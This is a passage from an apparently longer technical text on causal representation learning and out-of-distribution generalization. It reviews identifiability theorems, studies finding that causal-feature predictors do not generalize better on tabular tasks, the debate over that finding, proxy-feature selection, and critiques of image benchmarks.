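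Suppose someone photographs each cow twice, in front of unrelated backgrounds. Let Z₁ describe the animal and Z₂ the background, and let the network's learned feature be a function h(Z₁, Z₂). If the feature has the same value in both photographs of every pair, it cannot depend on Z₂. If it also keeps all the information about the animal, it must be a one-to-one function of Z₁. The network has then separated the animal from the background without using labels.

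Similarly, the general result is that the network can recover each shared block of variables separately from the others, but only up to a re-mixing within the block. This requires that the hidden variables determine the input through a smooth, invertible function, and that the shared property fail for any feature that involves variables outside the block. If both photographs of each cow always showed the same field, the second condition would not hold, and the network could not separate the animal from the grass.

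The groupings need not come from interventions. In a synthetic experiment, Yao and colleagues found that methods designed for interventional data needed only distributions that match in the right way. But recovering the variables does not show which of them cause which, and that still requires causal assumptions such as interventions. The theory restores a form of recovery with unlimited data, but it does not limit false causes or bound the risk in a new environment. The hospital team from the previous section could use the theory if some patients had been X-rayed on two different scanners, but the team cannot tell from a hospital label alone which features two images share.

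A more specific assumption can make it possible to predict the effects of unseen interventions. Rep4Ex, which Sorawit Saengkyongam and colleagues proposed in 2023, assumes that an observed action A, such as a dose, has a linear effect on the hidden variables Z. In the simplest case, Z = A + V, where V is noise independent of the dose, and the network's input is a nonlinear function of Z. The method searches for a feature whose average is a linear function of the dose.

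This requirement resolves the earlier ambiguity between a dot's position and its cube. If V is symmetric around zero, the average position at dose a is a, while the average cube is a³ + 3a·var(V), which is not linear in a. More generally, the requirement determines the hidden variables up to a linear re-mixing and a shift. If V varies enough that every value of Z can occur in training, the analyst can learn how the target depends on Z everywhere, and can then predict the average outcome at a new dose, even one outside the training range. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and covers new values of the same action, but not interventions that affect the hidden variables in other ways.

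### When every variable is observed

If all the variables are known and measured, three environments can be enough to determine the whole causal graph, even when the relations are nonlinear. Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove this in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* for a base environment and two others. They assume that the graph has no feedback loops, that there are no hidden confounders, that no causal effects cancel exactly, and that the noise terms can be recovered from the observed variables. The equations must be the same in all three environments, while the distribution of every noise term changes.

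In a two-variable example, X₁ = S₁ and X₂ is an unknown function of X₁ and the noise S₂. Subtracting the log-density of the data in the base environment from that in another environment cancels the term for how strongly the equations stretch or compress the noise, because that term is the same in both. The derivative of this difference with respect to X₂ is the product of a factor that depends on the equation for X₂ and is the same in every environment, and a factor that depends only on S₂. With two extra environments, dividing the derivative for one by the derivative for the other cancels the unknown first factor. The ratio depends only on S₂, so it is independent of X₁.

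The corresponding ratio for X₁ generally depends on both noise terms and is not independent of X₂. This asymmetry identifies the direction of the arrow. With more variables, the same argument gives the causal order, still with only two extra environments. Comparable theorems about recovering hidden sources from nonlinear mixtures require more environments as the number of variables grows.

The result restores recovery of the graph with unlimited data, and one can then use the graph to work out the effects of untried interventions. The supporting experiments use synthetic data, and there is no limit on false causes in finite samples. The theorem also requires the distribution of the noise in the target's equation to change across environments, whereas invariant causal prediction requires it to stay the same. Montagna and Locatello show that one can detect from the data when some noise terms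 have not changed, but what one can still learn about the graph in that case is an open question.

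## Whether causal predictors generalize better in practice

The worst-case theorems show an advantage for predicting a target from its causes when future interventions are strong and do not change the target's own equation. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested whether this advantage appears in ordinary data about people. They found no task in which a model restricted to causal features did better in a new environment than a model with all the features.

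### Sixteen prediction tasks

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and voting. Each is a classification task, such as predicting whether someone has diabetes or a high income. Each data set has several environments, and the researchers kept at least one for testing.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research and, for intensive care, the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. They also defined a wider group of "arguably causal" features, which adds those whose influence may run both ways or is plausible but uncertain. For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The wider group adds obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking, which people may change after a diagnosis. High blood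 pressure and heart disease are in neither group, because diabetes contributes to them.

| Task | What defines the environments | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Rough range of accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Region of the United States | 23 | 15 | 4 | 60–80% |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 82.5–83.5% |
| Unemployment | Level of education | 26 | 21 | 11 | 95–96% |
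| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 87–89% |

For each group of features, they trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for robustness, with 50 settings per method. They chose among the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The main results come from about 42,000 models.

In all 16 tasks, the models using all features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments, up to statistical error. Those using the arguably causal features came second, and those using only the causal features came last. The table shows that the differences in accuracy varied by task. The choice of features could make a large difference for income, while for diabetes and unemployment all the predictors, including a constant guess, were within about one percentage point of each other.

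The drop in accuracy between environments was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. The causal features had the smaller drop, which might justify their lower accuracy, only for deaths in hospital. Their models were stable in that task because they had learned almost nothing and predicted the more common outcome for everyone. The causal features led to essentially this kind of prediction in seven of the 16 tasks.

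*When Shift Happens* gives averages for eight of the tasks, using boosted trees with randomly chosen settings.

| Features | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in new environments | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 points |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 points |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 points |

Most of the loss comes from leaving out the uncertain causes. Leaving out the remaining features lowers accuracy in new environments by only 0.3 points, and it slightly raised the accuracy of a simple neural network in the same comparison, from 73.3% to 73.8%. The strict selection was bound to miss some parents of the target, so its poor results are weak evidence of how a model with all of them would perform.

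In five tasks, some features were effects of the target. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they predicted very poorly in the new environment. Adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether misclassifying a few features could explain the results. They removed or added single features and, in 14 tasks, tried 500 random subsets. Only one task had subsets that clearly beat the full set. The task was to predict whether a student would solve a problem in an online course, and accuracy at new schools rose when the model was trained without the feature for the skill the problem tested. That skill surely affects whether the student succeeds, so even this exception does not favour causal features.

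### Invariance methods and causal discovery

Eight tasks had enough training environments to test methods that search for invariance themselves. Nastl and Hardt tried IRM, one variant of IRM, and three related methods, including risk extrapolation, which penalizes differences in error between environments. None outperformed an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight.

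Invariant causal prediction could be run on six tasks. In four it rejected every set of features, and in the voting task it identified no causes. For unemployment it identified two features, a person's relationship to the head of the household and a measure of recent work. Nastl and Hardt consider the work measure an effect of unemployment. The PC algorithm, which infers causal graphs from conditional independence, identified causes in four of 14 tasks. It identified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, but Nastl and Hardt think diabetes causes high blood pressure.

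The four rejections suggest that one of the theory's premises is false, but the test may also have rejected sets for less interesting reasons. The income data used for causal discovery covered 121,154 people, and with a sample that large, a slightly wrong model of the relation is enough for rejection. In either case, the method was correct to return no causal predictors from these data.

### The dispute over what counts as causal

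Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the study had not tested the theory, because the chosen features lacked the property the theory relies on. They examined income, public health insurance and voting, the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models. Nastl and Hardt's appendix shows how much each feature's relation to the target changes between environments. This relation changed most for several features labelled causal, including race and place of birth for income, and age for public health insurance. It hardly changed for many of the features outside both causal groups.

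Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the labels are wrong or there are hidden confounders. The plots alone don't establish this, because each shows only one feature, and the relation between a target and a single cause can change even when the full set of causes is invariant, as the thermostat's slope did when hours at home went unrecorded. But together with the four rejections by invariant causal prediction, the plots make it hard to believe that the selected features formed invariant sets.

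The reply also includes a small synthetic experiment. The target is

Y = aX + s·(b·R) + N,

where X is called the causal feature, R is a group of features called non-causal, and N is noise with variance 1. In training s = 1. In one test s stays at 1, and in the other it becomes −1. Linear regression on all features did better in the first test, and regression on X alone did better in the second.

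If X and R are uncorrelated and have mean zero, and v is the variance of b·R, the model with X alone has expected squared error 1 + s²v and the full model has 1 + (1 − s)²v. The error of the model with X alone is 1 + v at both s = 1 and s = −1, while that of the full model rises from 1 at s = 1 to 1 + 4v at s = −1. The model with X alone has the lower error only when s is below one half, so the relation to R must lose more than half its strength but need not reverse.

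The experiment is an odd demonstration about causes, though. If the formula is read as a structural equation, R is a parent of Y, and changing s changes the equation for Y. The experiment shows that stable features outperform unstable ones, whatever their causal status.

Nastl and Hardt write that their findings don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. They add that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less so in California. Data in which the parents are unmeasured or their effects vary don't refute a theorem about invariant parents.

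The practical advice to predict from known causes fares much worse. Analysts who follow it have to choose features from background knowledge, as Nastl and Hardt did, and will make similar mistakes and omissions. Machlanski and colleagues object that the study did not check whether the features were stable before using them. Such a check is sensible, but it selects features by their stability, which makes the causal labels unnecessary. It also covers only the environments already observed.

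### When spurious features help

Features that are not causes can improve predictions in a new environment, which *When Shift Happens* attributes to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. These features may carry information about the confounders. In the paper's simulated example, Y rises with X within each environment, but both IRM and a regression on the pooled data fit a falling line. Adding a feature that the confounder affects improves the predictions.

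Its evidence that hidden confounding is widespread in the real data is weaker. It rests partly on estimates of how much information the environment adds about the target once the features are known. These estimates are about 2 for most of the data sets, but a yes-or-no target contains at most one bit of information, so they cannot be taken at face value.

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, work out when such a stand-in, or proxy, is worth using. With the variables renamed, their example is

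Y = H + C + N_Y;  X = H − C + N_X,

where C is an observed cause of Y, H is an unobserved one, and X is a proxy for H. All four source variables are independent and standard normal. Trained on such data, least squares predicts C if it has only C, and 1.5C + 0.5X if it has both. The following errors come from substituting the equations into these two predictions.

| Change in the new environment | Error using C | Error using C and X |
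|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of H moves by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to C | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to X | 2 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to H | 6 | 2.5 |

The spurious feature X improves predictions most when the hidden cause H shifts, which is when the observed cause predicts worst. X makes predictions worse only if its own noise grows by more than 2. If the mean of H shifts across the training environments, no set of observed features is invariant, so invariant causal prediction yields no usable predictor.

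Zuo and Wang therefore let the choice of features depend on the environment. Their method fits one predictor for each candidate feature set on the pooled data. It then summarizes the features in each training environment, for instance by their variances and correlations, and learns a rule that links these summaries to the set with the smallest error. In a new environment, it needs a batch of cases without outcomes to compute the summary and pick the set. In the example, noise added to X raises the variance of X and weakens its correlation with C, so the rule drops X.

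No such method can distinguish the cases in the last two rows of the table. Adding noise to X and adding noise of the same variance to H give exactly the same distribution of C and X, but the proxy should be dropped in the first case and kept in the second. Telling the cases apart requires outcomes from the new environment or knowledge of what happened there. The rule also can't learn when to drop a proxy unless some training environment disrupted that proxy.

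A theorem bounds how much worse the learned rule can be than the best rule of its kind, assuming that new environments are drawn at random from the same distribution as the training environments. The bound applies only to average error, not the worst case.

On the Washington bike rentals, with each day as an environment, the adaptive method had an average squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for least squares. The γ selected for anchor regression was 1 in every split, which makes it identical to least squares. A γ of about 2 was preferred in the earlier analysis of these data, but the aim there was to limit the error on bad days, whereas Zuo and Wang report the average error. Invariant causal prediction found no useful set of predictors, so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.4. The best method, with an error of 30.4, let every coefficient vary with the day's weather summary.

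That flexibility can increase error. In census data on income, with each state as an environment, the two adaptive methods performed almost equally and were less than 1% better than least squares. When the researchers replaced the learned summary with a fixed one, the fully flexible method had an error of 24.1 in Alaska, compared with 0.78 for least squares, because Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states. Zuo and Wang's own method, which in this study only adjusted the weight of each feature within one shared predictor, had an error of 0.89 there.

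Causal knowledge may also be more useful for guiding the search for features than for excluding them. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that builds new features from existing ones, using an estimated causal graph to guide the search without excluding anything outright. On census data, its models kept 91% to 95% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a rival system that built features from correlations alone did worse than the raw features. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the causal graph, but it is consistent with the finding that causal predictors perform worse because they discard information.

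### Image benchmarks and the shifts they contain

Invariance penalties have done no better on images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven data sets and found that carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the best results. For animal photographs from camera traps, *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists average accuracies at new locations of 53.0% for ERM and 50.5% for IRM, but a rerun of ERM reached only 48.6%, so the difference between the methods is no larger than the difference between runs. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) reports that ERM still often has the highest accuracy in new environments across popular benchmarks. Large pretrained models make the comparison even harder to interpret, because their web-scale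 training data may already contain the supposedly new kinds of image, as *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the benchmarks are at fault. On most of them, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new one, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If spurious features reduced accuracy in the new environment, the models that rely on them most should be more accurate in training but less accurate in the test. They conclude that most of these data sets contain no shift that makes relying on spurious features harmful, so a method gains no advantage by ignoring them. This agrees with the earlier calculation in which the causal predictor did better only after the noise in an effect of the target had tripled.

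A suitable benchmark needs a feature that predicts well in training and a test environment where relying on it is worse than ignoring it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a network that learned to recognize collapsed lungs partly by the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. Exposing the problem would require X-rays of untreated patients rather than more X-rays of treated ones. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which change many relations at once.

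Papers should also report benchmark results separately for each environment. In the coloured-digits results of *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), for instance, an average over the three environments would hide the failure of standard methods in the environment where the colours are reversed.

Choosing benchmarks on which ERM fails can make invariance methods look useful without showing that the shifts behind those failures are common. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this problem by searching within widely used benchmarks. The search found coherent groups of test images for which accuracy on the line breaks down, although it holds for the test set as a whole. Harmful shifts therefore occur in existing data. But the search was designed to find such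 groups, so it doesn't show how likely a hospital's own patients are to form one.

Methods other than invariance methods may also help when such shifts occur. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods on three image data sets with strong spurious features, using a few unlabelled images from the new environment. Some methods that align the distribution of features across environments did worse than ERM, probably because they aligned the backgrounds or colours. A method that guards against a range of plausible distributions for the new environment beat ERM by 39 percentage points on birds with misleading backgrounds, but by only 7 on coloured digits.

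Some of the most important tests can't be run. Nastl and Hardt mention a model built from the records of 78 hospitals to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. Patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk would also score well on data from other hospitals with the same policy. Exposing the mistake would require sending asthmatic patients home and recording how many died.
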